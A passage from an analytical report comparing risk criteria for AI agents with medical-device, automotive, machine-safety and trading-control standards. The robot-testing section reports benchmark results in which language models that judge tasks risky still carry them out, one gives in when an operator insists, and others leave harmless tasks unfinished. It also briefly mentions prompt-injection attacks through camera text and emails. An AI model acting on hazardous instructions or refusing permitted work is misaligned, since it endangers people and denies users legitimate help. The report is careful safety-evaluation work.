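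It is hard to score whether users can check the basis of the advice. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and physicians saw no support in the sources, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When they thought a source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). If every doctor in the ward example began with the right dose, the 50 wrong suggestions would lead to about four wrong doses at the first rate and about 33 at the second.

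The numbers are small, and a physician whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. An assessor should therefore test whether users can spot a wrong suggestion with the explanation in front of them, as well as checking that the tool provides sources.

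Time pressure can make people rely more on a tool's advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Half the estimates had a time limit. Experts abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not raise that rate, but it made the experts rely more on the AI, and the resulting errors were larger. The AI also offset some of the accuracy the experts lost when they hurried without it, so removing it from a busy ward could make matters worse. More experienced experts relied on it less. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among participants overall and by 9.6 among students. Assessors should therefore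 test the tool at the pace of the real job and with the staff who will use it, including junior staff.

### The medical software matrix

Medical regulators have long had a way to rate advice by its stakes. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published *Software as a Medical Device*, which covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. Its matrix rates this software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the information the software provides. Category IV has the greatest impact.

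| Role of the information | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Information is used to treat or diagnose if someone will act on it immediately or soon, or if it directly controls a therapy. It drives management if it aids treatment or diagnosis and guides the next step. It informs management if it sets out options or gathers data without triggering action soon. A condition is critical if accurate or prompt action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. In a serious condition, good decisions prevent lasting harm or needless procedures, but there is usually more time to act.

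IMDRF's examples show how both factors affect the category. Software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, while software that photographs and tracks the lesion to help a clinician decide is in category III. A calculator that helps diabetic patients work out their insulin before a meal is in category II. The hospital's dosing tool aids treatment, so it would be in category II for serious conditions and III for critical ones. Software for several conditions takes the highest category that applies, so a tool for the whole hospital would be in category III. This reflects the tool's danger better than ARC's high rating, which depends on the tool's access to patients' records.

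But the software would still get the same category in both wards. IMDRF lists 16 aspects that can affect patients' safety, including how much users rely on the output and whether they can detect an error, but it bases the category on the two factors in the matrix and states that other aspects, such as transparency, do not change it. This is reasonable because a regulator may categorise software before anyone knows which ward will use it. Some human factors still affect the category through the definitions. Urgency can make a condition critical, partly because it leaves users less time to reflect, and software for a serious condition counts as critical if lay people use it without specialist support.

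IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix with questions about the people involved. Assessors might ask whether a health professional is in the loop, whether that person has time to review the basis for the output, and how varied the patients are. IMDRF also notes that experts disagree on how to estimate the probability of a software failure, and suggests setting it to 1. For the dosing tool, an assessor would assume that a wrong dose has appeared on the screen and ask what happens next. This requires the assessor to consider the doctor's behaviour, but it also means that a more accurate tool gets no credit for making fewer errors.

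### The American test of independent review

American law puts more weight on whether the doctor can check the advice. Since 2016, a statute has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains the four criteria that such software must meet:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors.
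- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives health professionals recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables them to review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device. FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that revision on 29 January. Critics had complained that the 2022 version imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

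Under the new guidance, FDA still holds that software giving a single, specific treatment recommendation fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA gives examples, such as software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, but no general definition of "clinically appropriate". The dosing tool might benefit from this policy if a patient's kidney function left only one reasonable dose. If several doses were reasonable and the tool displayed just one, it would probably remain a regulated device.

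The revision also moved the limit on urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth, as Covington explains, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says it moved automation bias in the same way. FDA reasons that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A tool that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore escape enforcement, while one that predicts an event within 24 hours can't. FDA states that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing a 2004 paper. The results from Rosbach and colleagues support this only in part, because the time limit made errors larger but no more frequent.

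To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software, its results in clinical studies, and any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also show the doctor any missing or unexpected inputs. These disclosures cover much of what an assessor would want to know about subgroups and the basis of the advice. FDA adds that some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong advice. CORA's physicians had sources to review, but they still abandoned correct answers in 15 of the 23 decisions where a source seemed to support a wrong one.

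The four criteria also depend little on the stakes. Software that ranks over-the-counter allergy drugs and software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can both qualify as non-devices. The government can still issue an order to regulate software that is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. But the American test itself is nearly the reverse of IMDRF's matrix, which categorizes software by the stakes, not by the quality of review.

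| Criterion | ARC | IMDRF matrix (2014) | FDA guidance (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes of the decision | Indirectly, through reversibility and blast radius | Yes | Mostly through urgency |
| Accuracy by subgroup | No | No | Recommends that developers describe it |
| Calibrated confidence | No | No | Recommends that the output show gaps in the data |
| Checkable basis | No | No | Yes |
| Time pressure | No | In part, through "critical" | Yes |
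| Measured over-reliance | No | No | No |

Evidence for filling these gaps may also become harder to find. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation of medical software. FDA's decision-support guidance still refers readers to the IMDRF document with the same name as the withdrawn guidance.

### Whether a general rubric would be enough

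These points don't necessarily require a separate rubric for advice, since a general rubric could add the stakes of the decision and the quality of human review as two dimensions. Both apply well beyond hospitals. Automation bias can also affect a clerk who approves an AI purchasing agent's orders or someone who supervises a robot from a screen.

This proposal handles the two wards well if the anchors require measurement. Suppose the score is 1 when reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors, 2 when they catch 50% to 79%, and 3 when they catch fewer. The ward that follows 20% of wrong suggestions then scores 1, and the ward that follows 60% scores 3. The same anchors would work for the clerk, with wrong orders in place of wrong doses. If the anchor for a 1 were only "a qualified person reviews every output", both wards would score 1 and the new dimension would add nothing.

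Even with good anchors, the two dimensions leave out how often the tool is wrong. If two tools have the same stakes and quality of review, and reviewers accept 60% of their wrong recommendations, a tool that errs in 5% of cases leads to 30 wrong decisions per 1,000, while one that errs in 1% leads to six. Adding accuracy as a third dimension would fix this, and accuracy is also a general idea.

A single score for review can also hide the cases that matter most. CORA's physicians resisted 64.6% of wrong advice overall, which would score a 2 on these anchors. They would score a 1 when the sources seemed to offer no support and a 3 when the sources seemed to support the error. An assessor who didn't know to plant plausible sources alongside wrong answers could easily miss the problem. Someone who understands this kind of tool therefore has to design the test, even if the question comes from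 the general rubric. Three well-measured general dimensions might be enough to decide how much oversight a tool needs, but a hospital choosing between two dosing tools, or trying to improve one, would need the separate results for subgroups, confidence and time pressure.

Errors of omission are the hardest for a general score to capture because the reviewer never sees the omitted cases. IMDRF's 2025 document gives the example of software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes and shows clinicians only the patients above a threshold. A clinician could check every flagged patient perfectly and earn the best possible score for human review, while patients the software wrongly left out would get no review. An assessor would have to examine a sample of the unflagged records to find them.

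## Criteria for robots, vehicles and other physical agents

Someone in a robot's path may have no time to move, whereas a doctor usually has time to question a wrong dose. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, and a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and press the stop button. The robot covers 3 metres before it starts to brake, and nobody can undo any injury it causes.

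Stopping can also cause harm. The warehouse robot's bumper cuts the power, which is safe for a wheeled machine on a level floor. A two-legged robot that lost power would fall over, perhaps onto the person in front of it, and a car that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could cause a collision. ARC's medium tier includes a kill switch, but for these machines an assessor also needs to know what happens after someone uses it.

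Human control doesn't always improve safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), the Indian edition of an international report on AI in safety functions, describes a driver who takes over from an automated car because they don't know the road is icy and can't see why the car is going so carefully. A rubric that lowers the autonomy score whenever a person can step in would count the driver's ability to take over as a safeguard.

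The risk also depends on where the machine operates. A draft standard for mobile robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access. The same robot would be more dangerous in a shop, where children might run in front of it and nobody has had safety training.

### How carmakers rate a hazard

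ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has a method that accounts for most of this. Engineers rate each hazardous event separately, so one car has many ratings. As Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains, they choose a class on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
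- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). It refers to control by the driver, not by the car's electronics.

The three classes together give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D imposes the strictest requirements on development. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. These rows come from the full grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*:

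| Severity and exposure | C1 (easier to control) | C2 | C3 (hardest to control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |

Suppose a lane-keeping system could wrongly steer a car towards oncoming traffic. The crash could be fatal (S3), and the car is often on roads where it could happen (E4). If the steering motor can overpower the driver, the event is rated C3 and the level is D. If the motor is weak enough for nearly any driver to hold the wheel straight, the event is rated C1 and the level is B.

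ARC's reversibility dimension would not capture this difference, because a death is irreversible whichever motor the car has. Reversibility concerns what people can do after the harm, rather than in the seconds before it, which controllability covers. Fitting the weaker motor lowers the ASIL by two steps but leaves the reversibility score at 3.

The grid is equivalent to adding up the class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step of controllability therefore offsets one step of severity. Adding these classes is easier to defend than averaging a general rubric's scores, because all three describe parts of the same event's risk. But a potentially fatal event can be rated QM if it is rare enough and drivers can control it. Under ARC, a single 3 for reversibility would put the agent in the high tier however unlikely the event was.

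Controllability is also the hardest of the three classes to apply to an autonomous machine. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, so an assessor would presumably rate most of its events C3, and the scale would no longer distinguish between them. Even with a driver, two engineers could disagree about how many people would react in time, and a difference of one class changes the ASIL. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives a method and example results to guide these judgements, but only for collisions involving systems that control a vehicle's motion.

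### Permitted rates of failure

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, takes a different approach. It assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) to a safety function, such as the circuit that cuts the robot's power when something presses the bumper. For functions that operate continuously or often, each level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures, which Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists:

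| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

A warehouse with 100 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, accumulates 500,000 robot-hours annually. If every bumper circuit only just meets SIL 2, the warehouse can expect one dangerous circuit failure about every two years. That failure injures someone only if the robot hits a person before anyone notices the fault.

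Safety integrity levels (SILs) have a fixed meaning, unlike scores from agent rubrics. A SIL 2 function has the same maximum failure rate in a robot as in a chemical plant. But the levels are much narrower than those scores, and Electronic Design calls them one-dimensional because they involve only the probability of failure. Engineers have to consider how badly the machine could hurt people when they decide which level a function needs.

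### Why learned systems are hard to fit in

Testing alone can rarely establish such low rates. SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night could reach that total in 125 days. The same fleet would need more than three years for SIL 3, and any update to the model would arguably restart the count.

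Engineers can avoid most of this testing for hardware, because they know how often components such as relays wear out. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a page on the related standard for machinery, applies the hourly limits specifically to random hardware failures. A neural network that classifies a crouching worker as a box may repeat the mistake every time it receives a similar image, even though no hardware has failed.

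Safety engineers look for systematic failures in ordinary software by comparing the code with a written specification. According to the report from the Bureau of Indian Standards, this works poorly for machine learning because training data determines the system's behaviour more than a specification does, and the resulting parameters can be too complex for people to analyse. Conditions may also come to differ from those in the training data, and a system that keeps learning in use comes to differ from the version that engineers tested.

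The report responds by classifying both the technology and its use. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II can meet them in part, and extra methods can cover the rest. Class III has no known methods that reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. The usage levels describe how close the AI is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the warehouse robot |
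|---|---|---|
| A | Runs inside the safety system | A neural network spots people and triggers the brakes |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety system | An AI tool helps write the braking software |
| C | Affects the safety function indirectly | A neural network steers, and a separate scanner triggers the brakes |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | An isolated program plans next week's deliveries |

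The steering network belongs at level C because its mistakes affect how often the scanner has to act. The report offers no accepted route for Class III technology at levels A to C. At level D, developers can use any class of AI if they separate it well enough from the safety function. This favours designs in which AI runs the machine and a simpler device limits the damage. The approach is sensible, but it covers only hazards that the simpler device can detect.

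The report gives guidance and doesn't set requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will cover the same subject in more detail. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1* shows that the series' first part, titled "Requirements", became an official project in May 2024.

Carmakers have supplemented ISO 26262 with other standards instead of replacing it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short without a fault, as when a working camera misreads a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI. Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare how standards treat five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness. They find that ISO 26262 addresses none of them,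 while ISO/PAS 8800 addresses several.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its AI component. The paper argues that there is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

### Standards for industrial and humanoid robots

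ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and is one of the specific standards under more general rules for machinery. Its 2025 edition replaced the 2011 edition and, according to The Robot Report, took nearly eight years of work. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, from the American standards institute ANSI, lists the main changes to Part 1, which covers the robot itself. They include clearer functional-safety requirements and a division of robots into Class I and Class II. The standard also specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

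Part 2 covers the finished installation, from integration and commissioning to maintenance and decommissioning (ISO, 2025). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says Part 2 now explicitly includes the parts the robot handles, its intended use and its safeguards. It also absorbs an earlier document on robots that work alongside people. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the committee discourages the word "cobot" because it considers the application, not the robot, to be collaborative. For example, an arm that is safe when it passes a worker a sponge could be dangerous when it passes a knife. A framework that gives every physical agent the same typical scores cannot distinguish these cases.

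Humanoid robots fit these standards poorly. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. According to BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal-care robots does not apply in factories.

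ISO is developing a standard for self-balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, which is helping to draft the standard. On that schedule, the standard would appear around mid-2028. It would cover only industrial sites. Developers are moving faster than the standard. In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) that its model could control an entire humanoid as it walked across a room and put a watering can on a shelf.

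### Tests of robots controlled by language models

Scanners and bumpers respond to distance and contact, so they cannot detect that a robot is putting medicine within a baby's reach. Researchers have begun to test whether the AI models that control robots recognise such dangers.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions based partly on injury reports from American hospitals. The best models identified the likely injury in over 90% of written scenarios, but did worse with video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury were within 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time. The models also had to point to objects in pictures while obeying limits on the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and they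 broke these limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models may do better, and Parada describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far at following such constraints.

Later tests measured models' actions rather than their knowledge. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) tested seven models on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 19% of trials in which they controlled a simulated robot's grippers. Six of the models also controlled a physical robot, and they refused 18% of 612 trials. In 174 trials, a model complied with the burner task without mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability. The study used one wording for each task, but the similar refusal rates on the simulated and physical robots make the drop from written requests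 more convincing.

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a much wider set of 91 simulated household hazards, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of its door. They asked twelve models whether each instruction was risky, then told the same models to carry it out. None of the hazardous tasks could be completed safely, so the right response was to refuse. The table shows results for six of the models, in per cent.

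| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused for safety | Failed the task | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 23.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 | 26.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 4.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 93.8 | 2.9 |

The software could not simulate fire or injury, so an episode counted as harmful if the simulation reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model's output contained no mention of the victim or the hazard. Poisoning had the highest rate of harm, at 61.1% of episodes. A reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm across all twelve models from 37.4% to 30.4%.

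Qwen has the lowest harm rate in the table only because it could rarely do the tasks. Chang and colleagues saw a related effect in models that turn images and instructions directly into arm movements. When they trained one such model, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations, it completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. An assessor who relied on the harm rate alone could therefore mistake a robot's incompetence for safety, and would need to test the robot again after any upgrade.

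*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of talking and acting. It gave six models eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks, with the same information about the hazard whether they were answering a question or controlling a simulated arm. Unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in simulation. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accounted for the increase, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash going from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable change.

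Closed models also had weaknesses. Claude Fable 5.2 rarely acted on a dangerous instruction at first, but in about a quarter of the simulated episodes it gave in after the operator insisted. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left 20% and 28% of the harmless simulated tasks unfinished. A robot that often stops for no good reason may tempt its owner to switch off the safeguards.

These results partly conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, who found that closed models did refuse less often when they controlled a robot. GPT-6 Astra's results also differ between tests, with unsafe actions in at most 10% of Alt's episodes but harm in 39.2% of Chang and colleagues'. This may be partly because Alt's laboratory robot could look up records of what each container held, whereas Chang and colleagues often left the model to notice the hazard in an image. If a rubric used a single safety figure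 for each model, that figure would depend on the test chosen.

Robots can also be unsafe while doing ordinary tasks well. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, checked simulated robots for excessive force, objects that tilted too far or slipped in the gripper, and strain on the robot's joints. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke at least one safety limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. The scenes contained no people, so these figures concern rough handling more than injury. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that one team stopped its tests on real robots after a frontier model's unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

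The researchers chose the hazards deliberately, so none of these percentages is a failure rate of the kind that IEC 61508 uses. Converting them requires an estimate of how often a robot meets such hazards. If a household robot met one every 1,000 hours and acted unsafely 40% of the time, it would do something dangerous once every 2,500 hours, which is 40 times the maximum rate for SIL 1. The figure of one hazard per 1,000 hours is invented, and real figures are probably scarce. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that tests of physical agents remain concentrated in household simulators.

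### Risks that a general rubric would catch

Machine-safety methods deal with injury better than ARC does, but they leave out other risks. The Bureau of Indian Standards defines harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A warehouse robot that sends video of its workers to an outside company causes none of these, so it could pass every brake test while breaking privacy law. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that research on safer robot control does not by itself establish privacy, proper authorisation or safe use of long-term memory. ARC has dimensions for sensitive data, outside connections and data leaks, so an assessor using it would at least have to consider the video.

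Security is another gap, since a braking test would not show whether a stranger can give the robot orders. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes attacks that place deceptive text in front of a robot's camera, as well as tests that hide malicious instructions in emails. A general rubric that scores how freely an agent can be directed in plain language, as OWASP's AIVSS does, would flag both risks.

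Delegation matters more as robots begin to work in teams. Parada says that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can plan a task, direct the model that moves the robot, and coordinate with other robots. ARC's example gives physical agents a 1 for control over other agents, which would be too low for this system. But the rubric does cover this kind of control, unlike a safety rating for one machine's brakes.

General measures can also contribute to a machine-safety assessment. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using an agent's rate of unsafe actions and how readily people can interrupt it as evidence. Assessors would need to interpret interruptibility differently for a humanoid, because it has to stay balanced after someone interrupts it.

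Assessors of software agents could also borrow criteria from physical ones, for example by rating the severity, exposure and controllability of a purchasing agent's worst mistakes. An order for 500 chairs is fairly controllable if a clerk can cancel it before the supplier ships them, while an instant transfer to a fraudster is not. Each kind of agent would still need its own measurements behind the ratings. Payments, for instance, have no equivalent of the 200-newton limit on contact force that Fan and colleagues adapted from guidance on robots that work near people.

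## Criteria for agents that make payments and trades

Payment errors cost money, so an assessor can often estimate the damage directly. Suppose a purchasing agent starts paying fake invoices of $200 each. It makes 30 payments a minute, and 20 minutes pass before anyone notices. By then the company has paid out $120,000. If its bank gets 60% of that back, the company loses $48,000:

Loss = amount per payment × payments per minute × minutes to detection × (1 − share recovered)

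Another agent might make one $50,000 payment a day, with a manager approving each one. Its payments are 250 times as large, but a single mistake puts only $50,000 at risk, of which the company would lose $20,000 at the same recovery rate. Both agents could still get the same score on a rubric with one dimension for "transaction authority", because both move money out of the company's account. Investors and regulators made a similar mistake in the early 2000s, when they treated everything rated AAA as low risk, from company debt to the top slices of complex mortgage bundles (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025).

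The slower agent can be the riskier one. If the manager approves payments to a fraudster's account and nobody notices for 20 working days, the company will have sent $1 million.

The calculation also helps a company choose controls. Detecting the problem in two minutes instead of 20 would reduce the amount paid out from $120,000 to $12,000. A limit of $1,000 per payment would do nothing, because every payment is for $200. A total limit of $10,000 a day would stop the agent after 50 payments, or 100 seconds, even if nobody had noticed the problem.

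The share recovered often depends on how quickly the company finds the problem, so a fixed 60% is a simplification. Suppose the company can cancel any payment within 15 minutes of making it. If it finds the problem after 20 minutes, it loses only the $30,000 paid in the first five. If it takes an hour, it loses $270,000. An assessor should compare the time allowed for cancelling a payment with the time the company usually takes to notice errors.

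The formula gives the loss if every payment in the period is wrong. Calculating an expected loss would also require the chance that something goes wrong. The formula still covers more of the relevant factors than ARC, which rates transaction agents medium in its examples and has no dimension for the size or speed of payments.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known case of small automated orders adding up to a large loss predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explains what happened in a settled order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

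The router's servers still held old code that Knight no longer used. That code relied on a counter of shares traded to stop once a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code ran and sent orders to the market without stopping when customers' orders were complete.

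The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. The average trade involved about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115, so no single trade would have looked alarming.

The loss from trades depends on prices as well as amounts. Knight could sell what it had bought, and its final loss was about 7% of the value of the positions. But its own trading had moved prices against it and affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

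Knight had several chances to catch the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or issue automatic alerts about them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight would still have met a criterion that required only that people monitor the system.

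The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit could have stopped the router almost immediately, long before a person could have worked out what was wrong.

### Limits that work before the trade

American brokers already had to have such limits. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block bad orders before they reach the market. As the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) sets out, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

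- orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset total for credit or capital
- orders outside suitable limits on price or size, checked one at a time or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

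Most of this would suit a purchasing agent. A size limit could catch the order for 500 chairs, and a duplicate check could catch a second payment of the same invoice. Neither would necessarily catch 600 fake invoices with different numbers, but a limit on the total would. Knight also lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The equivalent for a purchasing agent is to compare its payments with what staff asked it to buy. The company should keep the limits in a system that the agent cannot change.

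The rule lets each broker choose its own limits, which may not be sensible. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds, could not justify them, or had poor procedures for changing them during the day. Some firms relied on several systems without considering their combined effect. An assessor should therefore ask how the company chose each limit, who can raise it, and whether an agent with three payment accounts could spend up to the limit on each.

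### The score in *Recursive Governance*

*Recursive Governance*, from July 2026, offers a score designed for agents in financial institutions. It combines the ten-point impact scale, whose top score is for unconfirmed access to trading or credit systems, with ratings for autonomy and tools. The business line's owner chooses the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. The autonomy scale runs from 1 to 5:

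| Autonomy | Human oversight |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action |
| 2 | A person may step in, but actions go ahead after a set time |
| 3 | A person reviews combined logs each day |
| 4 | The agent refers exceptions to people, who do not review routine actions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions |

Each tool also earns points. A tool that reads internal data gets 0.5 and one that reads outside data gets 1. A tool that makes reversible changes gets 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer, gets 5. The total cannot exceed 20. The formula is:

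Risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

The highest possible score is 38. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 1, the strictest, and a score below 15.2 puts it in Tier 3. The first row of the table comes from the paper, and the others use invented ratings. The two payment agents each have one tool for looking up suppliers and one for making irreversible payments.

| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Tool score | Risk | Tier |
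|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade execution agent | 10 | 5 | 13 | 35.2 | 1 |
| Thirty $200 payments a minute | 8 | 4 | 6 | 21.6 | 2 |
| One approved $50,000 payment a day | 8 | 1 | 6 | 7.2 | 3 |
| Warehouse robot, counting damage to stock | 3 | 5 | 5 | 11.0 | 3 |
| Warehouse robot, counting injury | 10 | 5 | 5 | 32.0 | 1 |

The cap on the tool score works well. In the paper's example, an agent with 60 read-only tools and little else stays in Tier 3 with a score of 9.2. If the formula added uncapped tool points to impact × autonomy, the agent would score 32, more than the 29 for an agent that values collateral.

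The formula also separates the two payment agents, which a single score for transaction authority might not do. But it separates them almost entirely by autonomy, and it gives too much weight to human approval. An agent that needs approval for every action can score at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in Tier 3 even if it makes payments of $50 million. Before deployment, a Tier 3 agent needs only checks on the spread of its outputs, whereas a Tier 1 agent must also pass tests with hidden malicious instructions. An approver who barely reads the requests would provide little protection against such instructions.

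Daily review also lowers an agent's score more than it should. An agent at the third level of autonomy can score at most 26, which keeps it out of Tier 1. Yet Knight's whole loss built up in less than an hour, and the faster payment agent could make 14,400 payments in an eight-hour day, sending out $2.88 million before anyone opened the log.

Reversibility has little effect on the risk score. If the bank made the agent's payments reversible, the tool score would fall by 2.5 points and the risk score by only one, out of a possible 38, whereas full recovery would reduce the loss to zero in the loss calculation. The paper presents the cap of 20 as a design choice that a real institution would need to calibrate, and the other weights probably need calibration too.

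The impact scale has no reference point for injury, so the assessor's choice of what to count can by itself move the robot from the bottom tier to the top. An assessor who counted only damaged stock might give it a 3. One who treated a serious injury as the worst outcome would give it a 10, and one who counted the likely compensation might choose a score in between. The list of tools also has no entry for moving an object, so the 5 in the table is based on an analogy between a collision and a wire transfer. The scale is reasonable for a bank's trading systems, but a warehouse would need new reference points before using it.

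### Proof of the user's authority

A spending limit restricts how much an agent can pay, but a seller or bank also needs to know whether the user agreed to a particular purchase. Several payment protocols (shared technical rules for handling a transaction) are designed to provide evidence of the user's agreement.

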